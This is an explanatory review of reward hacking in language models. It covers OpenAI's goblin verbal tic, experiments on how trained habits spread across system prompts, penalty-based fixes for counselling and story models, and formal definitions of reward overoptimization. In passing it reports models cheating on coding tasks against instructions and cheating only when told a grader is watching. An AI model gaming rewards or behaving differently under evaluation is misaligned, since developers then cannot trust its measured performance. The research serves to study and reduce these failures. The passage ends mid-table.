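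A better target is a preference that changes with the question, and the hedging repair came close to producing one. Before the repair, the Llama-based Skywork model preferred the plain version of an answer to the hedged one on nearly all MMLU questions, whether or not it could identify the right answer. Afterwards, it preferred the plain version on 65% of the questions it got right and 34% of those it got wrong.

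## The goblins in OpenAI's GPT-5 models

Fein and colleagues started from reward models and looked for biases that a policy might learn. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, starts instead from a habit ChatGPT had developed of comparing things to goblins, and traces it back to a reward used in training.

Users had reported phrases such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins", one of several examples in Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression only weakly tied to what the conversation needs, a definition the goblins fit well.

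### The reward for the Nerdy personality

OpenAI first saw the pattern in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them. Since the launch, the frequency of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

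The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found most of them in responses from Nerdy, a personality that ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt described a playful, wise mentor who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the others (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5).

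The system prompt explained part of this, but the increase from one model to the next suggested that training was responsible too. OpenAI had used a separate reward signal to encourage the Nerdy personality. Using its coding agent, Codex, it took responses that models had written during reinforcement learning and compared those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward tended to score the responses with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

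The audit shows only an association, as do the counts of bold type in chosen and rejected responses. A response with a goblin was probably more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. OpenAI doesn't report a test on pairs of responses that differ only in the creature. It also doesn't report how large the advantage was; 76.2% is the share of datasets in which there was one. Whether the reward favoured the creature or the playfulness matters little for the policy, because training makes everything in a high-scoring response more likely, including words that contributed nothing to the score.

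The reward seems to have favoured responses that mentioned creatures for most tasks, if not all. But OpenAI applied it only under the Nerdy system prompt, and users who chose that personality had asked for some whimsy. If the habit had stayed there, the model would only have been mildly overdoing a style that users had requested.

### Spread during reinforcement learning

To find out why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy prompt, OpenAI tracked how often they were mentioned with and without the prompt over the course of training. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI concludes that the Nerdy training also caused the rise in mentions without the prompt.

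If training increases goblin mentions by the same factor in Nerdy and other responses, the spread is easy to miss in the overall figures because Nerdy's share of the mentions doesn't change. Suppose that 1 in 100 Nerdy responses mentions a goblin and 1 in 7,800 of the others does, which matches the 78-fold difference. If training multiplies both rates by ten, they become 1 in 10 and 1 in 780, and Nerdy still accounts for two thirds of all mentions. The concentration in one personality therefore can't show whether the habit has spread.

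The reward itself favoured lists in letters of condolence, but nothing rewarded goblins outside the Nerdy condition. In the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the score changes the probabilities for each prompt separately, so an ideally trained policy would have mentioned goblins more often only under the Nerdy personality. Real training adjusts one set of parameters that produces the answers to every prompt, so a change that makes "goblin" more likely under one system prompt can make it more likely under the others.

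The KL penalty does little to prevent this when the habit is rare. If one counts only whether a response mentions a goblin, a rise from 1 in 7,800 to 1 in 780 has a KL divergence of about 0.002. A rise in the share of lists from 30% to 46% has a divergence of about 0.057, roughly thirty times as large. A policy can therefore make an odd word ten times as common with almost no increase in the penalty. OpenAI has not published the penalties it used.

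### Reuse of the model's own answers

In the second step, the habit spread through the training data. Developers often use a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given text. If a reward had strengthened a habit in the model that wrote the examples, fine-tuning on them teaches the habit directly, without a reward. The newly trained model then shows the habit more often, and its answers may also be used as examples.

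OpenAI searched the supervised data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI does not report how many examples it found, or whether any had been written under the Nerdy prompt and then reused without it. Such reuse would have taught the model to mention goblins in ordinary conversation.

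The loop resembles iterative DPO, where resetting the reference model after each round weakens the penalty for drifting from the original model. A new model first trained to imitate an altered one starts with that change, and any further reward builds on it.

### A controlled test of the spread

OpenAI did not retrain a model without the Nerdy reward or without the recycled answers, so its account can't separate their effects. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a related question with small open models in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They instructed Qwen3-4B to always include a goblin in its answers to ordinary questions. When asked for the time in Perth, for example, it mentioned the ancient wisdom of the goblins. They then fine-tuned models to imitate such answers, using one system prompt per run, and counted mentions of goblins under that prompt and others.

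How far the habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt. When Qwen3-4B learned the habit under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and in 39.4% under other prompts. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the gap between the two rates was 61.9 points, so the habit was almost entirely confined to that prompt.

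Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona, the ordinary helpful assistant, which influences a model's answers under every system prompt. Training alters this persona mainly when the training prompt resembles the default. Before fine-tuning, they tested this by measuring how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their default state. Across 15 prompts and four behaviours, the farther a prompt moved the activations, the less widely the trained behaviour spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

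They also trained some models twice, first with no system prompt and then under one of three more specific prompts. The figures are averages over the three:

| Goblin training | Goblins under the specific prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under the specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt, then under the specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

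The second row is compatible with OpenAI's finding that the effects of its Nerdy training spread, because Zhao and colleagues measured the gap in percentage points, while OpenAI measured relative growth. If a model almost never mentions goblins to begin with, even a rise of 0.4 percentage points is a large relative increase. OpenAI's own figures also show that the habit remained far more common under the Nerdy prompt.

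The third row suggests how the two steps may have reinforced each other. Once recycled answers had taught a model to mention goblins by default, the effects of further training under the Nerdy prompt could have spread much more widely than in a fresh model. This is a conjecture, because the models in the experiment learned by imitating examples that all contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI's models learned from a reward that only tended to favour creatures. Reinforcement learning may spread habits more readily than imitation does. In the one reinforcement learning experiment that Zhao and colleagues ran, Qwen3-4B learned to cheat on coding problems under a programmer prompt, and then cheated just as often under a prompt that told it not to.

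Their remedy penalizes the model for drifting under the default prompt while it trains under another. When Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under a helpful-assistant prompt, the penalty cut the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%. The rate under the training prompt was 61.0%, slightly higher than without the penalty. A developer could in principle use the same penalty to keep a personality's style from spreading beyond that personality, though the experiments cover only models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

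Learned behaviour does not always spread this far, or follow the boundaries the developer set. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed, automatically graded tasks. The model learned to cheat on other graded tasks but behaved normally on ordinary requests, unless the prompt said that a grader would mark its answer.

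### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, shortly after launching GPT-5.4, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. OpenAI also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data that contained the creature words.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet the creatures were more common in its answers than in GPT-5.4's. This is the clearest sign that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt.

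Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt that Codex gives the model before the user's request. The instruction, which Willison (2026) quoted the day before OpenAI explained it, forbids any talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". It appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*. OpenAI also published a command that launches Codex without the instruction.

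The instruction requires a connection between the creature and the question, which the trained habit lacked. But it doesn't change the model's parameters, so the habit can return wherever the instruction is missing or the model fails to follow it. Filtering the data and removing the reward address the cause, but they can only help models trained afterwards.

### Why the reward favoured creatures

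OpenAI does not explain how it built the Nerdy reward. It could have been a reward model trained on people's choices, or an LLM judge that graded how well a response fitted the personality. Mother Jones wrote that human evaluators had ranked the playful responses higher, but OpenAI's account mentions no human evaluators. The case is therefore good evidence of how a policy picks up and spreads a rewarded habit, but weak evidence of what annotators like. By contrast, researchers tried to measure whether readers preferred the word "delve".

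Several commentators asked why a reward for nerdiness would favour goblins. One suggested cause was the nickname "research goblin", which bloggers and users had given GPT-5, but people had noticed goblins in ChatGPT's answers as early as April 2025, before GPT-5 existed. OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. A commenter on *Goblin mode 24 hours later*, a forum post written before the Codex instruction had been explained, pointed out that fantasy creatures have long been part of programmers' slang. Another quoted an early Unix manual in which a gnome deep in the system collects what the user types. If OpenAI used a language model to judge nerdiness, that model could have learned from such texts to associate nerdiness with goblins. This is a guess, but it would explain the preference even if no annotator shared it.

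OpenAI also gives no absolute rates. The BBC observed, in a report relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *ChatGPT nu mai are voie să vorbească despre goblini, porumbei sau ratoni*, that a rise of 175% may still amount to few responses. A small test in the forum post, which put short questions to five GPT-5 models ten times each, shows how hard the habit was to see from outside. Asked for a favourite word that starts with g and ends with n, GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.5 never did. Asked an open question about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins in one of ten answers, and the later models never did.

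The author took this as evidence against a cause in preference training, but OpenAI's explanation soon undercut that conclusion. Ten answers without a goblin are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with goblins appearing in up to about 26% of answers. The questions also asked directly about goblins or fantasy, whereas the habit was to use creatures as metaphors.

### After GPT-5.5

The goblins did not disappear at once. On 5 May 2026, TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* reported that they had suddenly turned up in a long conversation about a presentation, including "a tidy little file-format goblin wearing a necktie". One conversation isn't enough to tell how common this was. Long conversations may also encourage such habits, because a metaphor the model has used once stays in its context for the rest of the exchange.

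Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joked that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins", but nobody seems to have published GPT-6 counts comparable with the earlier ones. Wu and colleagues, whose review covers OpenAI's releases up to GPT-6.1 Sol in late September 2026, found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in any of the newest models. In September OpenAI published examples of how it had reduced stock terminology and awkward phrasing in GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Other habits have appeared since. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* describes an increase in swearing in August, which may have an unrelated cause.

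A forum essay, *The goblins are the paperclips*, argues that people noticed this habit only because it was a single noun that anyone could search for. Rewards may spread other habits just as widely, such as a change in how often a model uses a tool or how confident it sounds, and a word search would not find them. The essay says such cases are probably much more common than the ones people notice. That is plausible but hard to check. The goblins give it some support, because OpenAI measured a 175% increase in the word's use in November but did not look for the reward behind it until several months and another model later.

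## Counselling and story-writing models trained on human preferences

OpenAI had released several models that mentioned goblins before it traced the habit to a reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tracked habits as they spread during training. They trained one model to counsel patients and another to write short stories, each using a reward model built from human choices, and regularly tested both on outside benchmarks.

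### Two reward models and two benchmarks

Both policies started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open chat model, which the researchers first fine-tuned for the counselling task. At each of the 200 training steps, the policy wrote 16 responses to each of 32 prompts, and the reward model scored them. Training then made a response more likely if it scored above the average for its prompt and less likely if it scored below.

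For counselling, the prompts were 10,000 samples of real conversations with patients, and the policy had to write the counsellor's next reply. The reward model learned from about 30,000 preference samples derived from clinical psychologists' annotations. Both datasets belong to Sword Health, where most of the researchers work. The conversations are private to protect patients, so outsiders can't repeat this half of the study.

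The story half uses the public reward model from *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026), trained on 43,827 pairs of stories posted in reply to the same prompt on Reddit's WritingPrompts forum. In each pair, the preferred story has more upvotes even though it was posted later, because an older story has had more time to collect votes. The longer story had won 65% of the original pairs, so the researchers discarded pairs until length gave no advantage. In an earlier version of the paper, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

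This reward model agrees with readers on 78% of test pairs, but it is much less reliable on text written by language models. Fein, Russo and colleagues had two GPT models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then showed people the ones that the reward model scored highest and lowest. People preferred the highest-scoring story only 56.4% of the time. In the new experiment, the reward model scored only stories written by language models.

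Two benchmarks stand in for true quality. Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) developed the counselling benchmark, *MindEval*, at the same company with clinical psychologists. One language model plays a patient from a written profile, the policy plays the counsellor, and another language model grades the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. The story benchmark, EQ-Bench Creative Writing, uses a language model to grade 96 samples on 22 criteria and converts the grades to a scale from 0 to 100. Baldo and colleagues used GLM 5.2 as the judge for both benchmarks and as the simulated patient.

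### Higher reward, worse answers

The reward model's score rose throughout both runs. The counselling benchmark score rose to 3.69, then fell to 3.37 by step 200. The story benchmark score peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8. Baldo and colleagues treat a falling benchmark score alongside a rising reward as the sign of reward hacking. They report only one run per condition, but a single unlucky run can't explain the pattern, because the same rise and fall appeared in two more counselling runs, one with longer conversations and one with a retrained reward model.

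The pattern also appears when rewards are not learned from preferences. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to satisfy written checklists for medical and scientific questions. A cheap language model judged the answers during training, and a stronger one served as an independent check. In the main medical run, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met the structural criteria but contained little information.

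Yang and colleagues argue that a biased judge could not produce such a divergence by itself, because a constant bias moves the whole curve up or down without bending it. This argument holds for a judge that is equally harsh on everything, but not for one that dislikes a particular feature, because its scores would fall as the feature became more common, whether or not people minded it. The counselling benchmark is open to this objection because Baldo and colleagues used a version of the judge's instructions with guidelines on length, and the policy's replies grew longer during training.

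The judge's score for the policy on natural, unformulaic communication fell from 3.29 at the peak to an average of 2.52 near the end, which accounts for about half of the overall decline. The score for clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54.

It is unclear how much to trust that judge. Pombal and colleagues validated the benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge instead of GLM 5.2, and had four psychologists grade the same conversations. The rank correlation between any two psychologists was between 0.12 and 0.39, and the judge's correlation with each psychologist was between 0.16 and 0.42. The judge therefore agreed with the psychologists about as weakly as they agreed with each other. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), which compares language models with human experts over 70,000 ratings, found that the models inflate scores and are less precise about empathy.

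Baldo and colleagues partly answer this concern by having two other language models grade the same counselling conversations. Scores fell from 3.85 to 3.54 with Kimi-K3 as judge and from 3.90 to 3.36 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. However, all three judges are language models and may share preferences. Psychologists could test the decline more directly by comparing the policy's replies at its peak with those from the end of training, but Baldo and colleagues report no such comparison.

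### "Okay" and "galactic"

The researchers tested successive versions of each policy on prompts outside the training data. Across 1,000 different conversations, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none at the start of training to about 60% by the end. Almost every story contained the word "galactic", although the 971 prompts had little in common.

The counselling replies also combined several habits, repeating the patient's words at length, explaining why a technique works, and ending with a choice between two options. More than 90% of the replies showed at least one of the 20 habits the researchers catalogued, and the average reply showed more than four, almost three times as many as at the start.

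In one conversation, the patient said that meeting his wife after her dental appointment and having ice cream had made him smile. The policy praised his framing and asked what his wife was like "on that first date", though nobody had mentioned a first date. It then offered to talk about his family or something else instead.

Readers' tastes don't obviously explain the use of "galactic". Fein, Russo and colleagues applied Movva and colleagues' method for analysing preference data and found that readers leaned slightly towards characters' inner thoughts and slightly against extended world-building. The reward model may be unreliable on stories unlike those it learned from. The word may also be a by-product of a wider theme that scored well, since the researchers saw the policy inflating the stakes of its stories to a cosmic scale. Like OpenAI in the goblin case, Baldo and colleagues don't report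 a test of whether the reward favours the word itself.

The same weakness is clearer with length. Fein, Russo and colleagues balanced the training pairs by length, but the policy still learned to write stories of well over 2,000 words, with repeated epilogues. The stories in the training pairs averaged about 550 words and none exceeded 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words), so balancing the pairs gave the reward model no evidence about longer stories.

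Training compares each reply with the average for its group, which helps explain why a habit becomes so common and stays. Suppose the reward model adds 1 point for opening with "Okay". If 4 of the 16 replies to a prompt open this way, the group's average rises by 0.25, so each of the four gains 0.75 relative to the average and each of the others loses 0.25. If 15 do, each gains only 0.06, but the remaining reply loses 0.94. Once all 16 do, the bonus cancels out, and training has no reply without the habit to reinforce.

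Habits also appeared in the policy's reasoning, the text it writes before its answer. In the story task, the share of reasoning texts that named the forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. The reward model scores only the finished story, but training also reinforces the reasoning that led to it. Naming the forum may have helped the policy write what the forum's readers upvote, though this is a guess. These habits matter because developers read models' reasoning to check for misbehaviour, and they may learn less from reasoning that has been reduced to stock phrases.

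### Harmless once, harmful in most replies

Opening replies with "Okay" or setting stories in a galactic empire becomes a problem when a model does it repeatedly, as with "rather than". One such opening does no harm, and one such story may be good. A reward model that scores one response at a time can't detect the repetition.

A patient encounters the repetition within a single conversation. If 60% of replies open with "Okay", a conversation with five counsellor replies will contain three such openings on average. With stories, the repetition appears across requests. A reader may enjoy one space epic, but someone who asks for a ghost story, a comedy and a bedtime tale gets a space epic each time.

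A reward model that sees the earlier replies could in principle give the fourth "Okay" a lower score. Baldo and colleagues tested this with longer counselling exercises in which the policy wrote up to four replies and a simulated patient answered between them. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the policy's reward was the average score. The benchmark still rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and some of the same habits appeared, such as asking several questions at once. One possible reason is that the psychologists' data contained few conversations in which a counsellor repeated a habit turn after turn, so the reward model had little chance to learn that such repetition is a fault.

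Some habits were harmful even when they appeared only once. Early in training, for example, high-scoring stories contained garbled fragments, such as stray Chinese characters in the middle of an English sentence.

### Penalties written during training

The researchers' remedy, Dynalize, leaves the reward model alone and adds penalties as habits appear. It has four steps:

- Every five training steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent responses, two from each of 16 prompts. It also sees their scores, whether each beat its group's average, and the penalties already in force.
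- It looks for faults in the high-scoring responses and describes each in a sentence or two. It must find the fault under at least two prompts, and a second check discards any that an existing penalty covers. At most one new penalty enters at a time.
- A smaller and faster model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every response the policy writes against all the current penalties.
- When no response the judge checks in a step triggers a penalty any more, the penalty lapses.

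The reward for a response y to a prompt x is then

reward = r(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of current penalties that y triggers)

If a reply scores 2.0 but triggers three penalties of 0.5 each, it ends up with 0.5 and falls below a plainer reply that scores 1.2 and triggers none. A habit that adds less than 0.5 to the reward model's score lowers the total once it is penalized. Whether 0.5 is a large penalty depends on how far apart the scores within a group usually are.

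The counselling run produced 20 penalties and the story run 15. "Okay" at first spread just as it had without penalties, and stopped spreading only at step 47, when a new penalty explicitly covered filler openings such as "Okay, so". Some rarer habits vanished within a few steps of being penalised, but the most common ones persisted at low rates until the end.

| Benchmark | Reward model only: peak | Reward model only: step 200 | With penalties: peak | With penalties: step 200 |
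|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (1 to 6) | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories (0 to 100) | 58.9 | 54.8 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peak and made the later decline much smaller, but didn't eliminate it. The final reward model score was lower with the penalties, at 0.92 against 1.00 in counselling and 10.93 against 12.19 in stories, because the policy produced less of what the reward model scored highly.

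A developer could also avoid most of the decline by stopping training at the peak. At step 200, the penalised policy scored 0.11 points higher in counselling and 1.6 points higher in stories than a policy stopped at its peak. However, stopping there requires an outside benchmark good enough to locate the peak, which the penalties do not need.

GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the benchmarks, which weakens the comparison. A policy that avoids what GLM 5.2 penalises should score well when GLM 5.2 is the judge. In counselling, reassuringly, the other two judges also scored the penalised policy higher near the end of training, by 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 for GLM 5.2. The researchers report no such check for stories, where the penalties look more like matters of taste. One penalty applies to a climactic twist that reveals hidden heroism, and another to a world built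 as a metaphor for an emotion. Fein, Russo and colleagues read pairs from the forum and noticed that the winning stories often had an unexpected twist.

The check for duplicates was also loose. Judging by their descriptions, at least five of the 20 counselling penalties are for explaining why a technique or topic matters when the patient hasn't asked. A reply could therefore lose up to 2.5 points for one such explanation. The judge is given the conversation, so it can avoid penalising explanations the patient requested. In this respect, the penalties are better targeted than a uniform length penalty.

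As Baldo and colleagues acknowledge, a penalty can be added only after the model has developed the habit it targets. The habit must also be common enough to show up in a sample of 32 responses. If 10% of responses share it, and they are spread evenly over the prompts, it will appear under at least two of the 16 sampled prompts about 84% of the time. At 5% the chance is 47%, and at 1% it is 4%. The proposer has many chances to find the habit, since it gets about 40 samples in a run of 200 steps, but it must also identify the habit as a fault. It would probably miss a word as rare as "goblin".

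Each run also covered a single task with similar prompts, which makes repetition easy to spot. A general chat model trains on many kinds of request at once, and a habit confined to one kind would be harder to find. The researchers leave that case to future work. Sword Health also has a commercial interest in methods like this one. Its *Beyond Prompting* (2026) promotes the company's own mental-health model by citing psychologists' preference for it.

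*Rubric Dropout* also changes the reward during training, ignoring a random 30 to 50% of the checklist at each step so that no single criterion is rewarded every time. In the largest models tested, dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by 2 points on medical questions and 7 on scientific ones. The method needs no second model to find the faults, but it works only where the reward is a list of criteria.

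### Retraining the reward model on the habits

The obvious way to fix a reward model that scores the wrong things highly is to retrain it on better data. Baldo and colleagues did this with the counselling reward model, using the catalogue of habits Dynalize had produced and its many examples of each.

The new preference pairs came from replies that the policy had written during training. In each pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalties and scored in the top quarter under the old reward model, while the rejected reply to the same prompt triggered at least one penalty. A new reward model was then trained on these roughly 15,000 pairs and the original 30,000 or so.

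The new reward model's accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, against 78.48% for the old one. When the researchers trained a new policy against it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Adding penalties during training again gave better results than using the new reward model alone.

Baldo and colleagues describe the habits found in this run as mostly different from the earlier ones, and several clearly are. The proposer now flagged single-word or fragment replies such as "Night.", praising patients' remarks as "really useful", and asking what a patient had felt during an exercise they hadn't yet done. The one-word replies suggest an overcorrection, since many of the rejected replies in the new pairs were long-winded.

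But judging by their descriptions, about half of the 15 new penalties resemble ones from the first run. These cover stacked questions, questions with ready-made options, repeating the patient's words and explaining the clinical reasons for a suggestion. So the policy found new weaknesses and kept using some that the new pairs were meant to remove.

The way the researchers built the pairs may be part of the reason. The two replies in a pair differed in many ways besides the habit, unlike those in the rewritten pairs that reduced the preference for jargon and vagueness. The reward model could therefore fit many of the pairs without learning to penalize the habit. Every preferred reply had scored well under the old reward model, so the new one could inherit any preferences that nobody had identified. Two thirds of the training data was also unchanged.

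The experiment covers one round of retraining on one private dataset, and further rounds with tighter pairs might do better. Test-set accuracy, at least, did not show whether the repair had worked. It barely changed, and the faults appeared only after the researchers trained another policy.

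## How this failure relates to specification gaming and reward hacking

The counselling and story-writing models earned more and more reward while their benchmark scores fell. Researchers had seen the same problem in game-playing agents years before ChatGPT, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from that work.

### The boat race and the cleaning robot

Most players of the boat-racing game CoastRunners see the goal as finishing quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The developers who trained an agent on it assumed the points would reflect the goal of finishing, according to OpenAI's *faulty reward functions*. Instead, the agent circled, hitting the same targets repeatedly. Google DeepMind (2020) traces the failure to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps toward a goal as well as for reaching it.

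The agent met its objective as written but didn't do what the objective was meant to achieve, so this is specification gaming. Because the objective was a reward, it is also reward hacking. The game counted the points correctly, but a chat model's reward has an extra weakness because developers estimate it from people's choices, and the estimate can be wrong.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It involves a true reward, which measures what people want, and a proxy, which is what training uses. Write J(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

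J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A developer who moved from π to π′ would see the score rise and end up with a worse policy.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 and is worth 2. The proxy is hackable because it gives the higher score to the option the owner values less.

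A proxy that counts both the attic and the bedroom isn't hackable if the robot always cleans the same rooms, because the one uncounted room can't outweigh a counted one. It becomes hackable if the robot can choose randomly whether to clean a room. Switching from always cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, raises the proxy reward from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that once policies can act at random, as language models do, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant.

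A definition that covers nearly every proxy doesn't help a developer identify the dangerous ones. Suppose a list improves nine answers out of ten by 1 point and makes the tenth, a letter of condolence, 3 points worse. The proxy adds 0.69 for a list every time, including in the letter.

| Policy | Average proxy reward from lists | Average true value of lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, with lists in 30% of answers of both kinds | 0.21 | 0.18 |
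| Lists only where they help | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Lists in every answer | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Moving from lists where they help to lists everywhere raises the proxy and lowers the true value, so the proxy is hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a narrower definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under the starting policy, and under it a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse than the starting policy. The policy with lists everywhere has a true value of 0.60, compared with 0.18 for the starting model, so the proxy isn't hackable by this definition. The condolence letters are therefore a case of reward hacking if the trained model is compared with the best one developers could have had, but not if it is compared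 with the model it replaced.

### How far a reward model can be pushed

Neither definition predicts how far a model can be optimised against a reward model before quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of them. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

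They measured distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score, set to 0 at the start, followed one curve for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-N: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

In both, α sets how fast quality improves at first and β how quickly the decline sets in. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. For best-of-N, the distance follows from the number of samples, since KL = log N − (N − 1)/N. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

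| Samples N (about) | Distance d (about) | True quality (about) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

With these values, picking the answer with the highest proxy score from 22,000 would be no better for the user than picking it from 6, although that score would keep rising as the number of answers grew.

Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-N formula using results for N up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to 60,000. The gold score declined more slowly with larger proxy reward models. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score reachable at a given KL distance. It had about the same effect as stopping training early, but the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

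They also considered why quality falls at all. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, then among answers with a given proxy score the average true reward would be

true reward = proxy score × (variance of true reward) / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

with both measured from their averages. If the two variances are equal, each point of proxy score brings half a point of real quality. This is disappointing, but quality still rises with the score. Noise of this kind therefore can't explain a decline, and the researchers mainly blame answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Their example is length. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may infer that longer is always better, and training then pushes the policy to lengths where this is false. They had seen policies do this in other experiments.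 The overlong stories that Baldo and colleagues' policy wrote fit the same explanation.

Later work has confirmed the general shape of these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. With GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score, the formula's error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. Adding a correction for length changed the balance between win rate and distance but did not remove the decline, and may have made it worse, so the policies were evidently over-optimizing something besides length.

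Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, in which the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developer allows. Moving further from the starting model pays off until K reaches about log M, and beyond that point the comparisons contain too little information to guide the policy. Under this rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable improvement by only about 40%.

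They tested the part of the rule about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and it explained 95 to 99% of the variation in peak quality. For the smallest proxy, growth proportional to log M fitted about as well as growth proportional to the square root of log M, so it is more certain that growth is slow than which form it takes. The experiments used neither human preferences nor policies trained by reinforcement learning.

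A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee safety either. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, give an example with three responses, where the good one appears often in the data and a poor one appears only once. Because preferences are probabilistic, the poor response may win its single comparison by chance, and DPO and several related methods then overrate it. The resulting policy has at least a 10% chance of falling more than 0.15 short of the best one available, on a scale from 0 to 1, however strong the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Rashidinejad and Tian recommend giving less weight to responses that the data barely covers, whether or not the starting model would write them.

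### Labels, reward models and tests

Gao and colleagues note that their experiment captures only the mismatch between the labels and the proxy reward model, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. With real annotators, the labels may also differ from what people want. When a program or checklist replaces the reward model, a policy can pass without doing what the developers intended. The resulting answers may look alike, but the fault can be in the reward model, the labels, or the program or checklist.

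| Where the fault lies | What happens | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The labels | People prefer the feature, and the reward model learns this correctly | Lists and headings; Arena voters' dislike of refusals, even of toxic requests |
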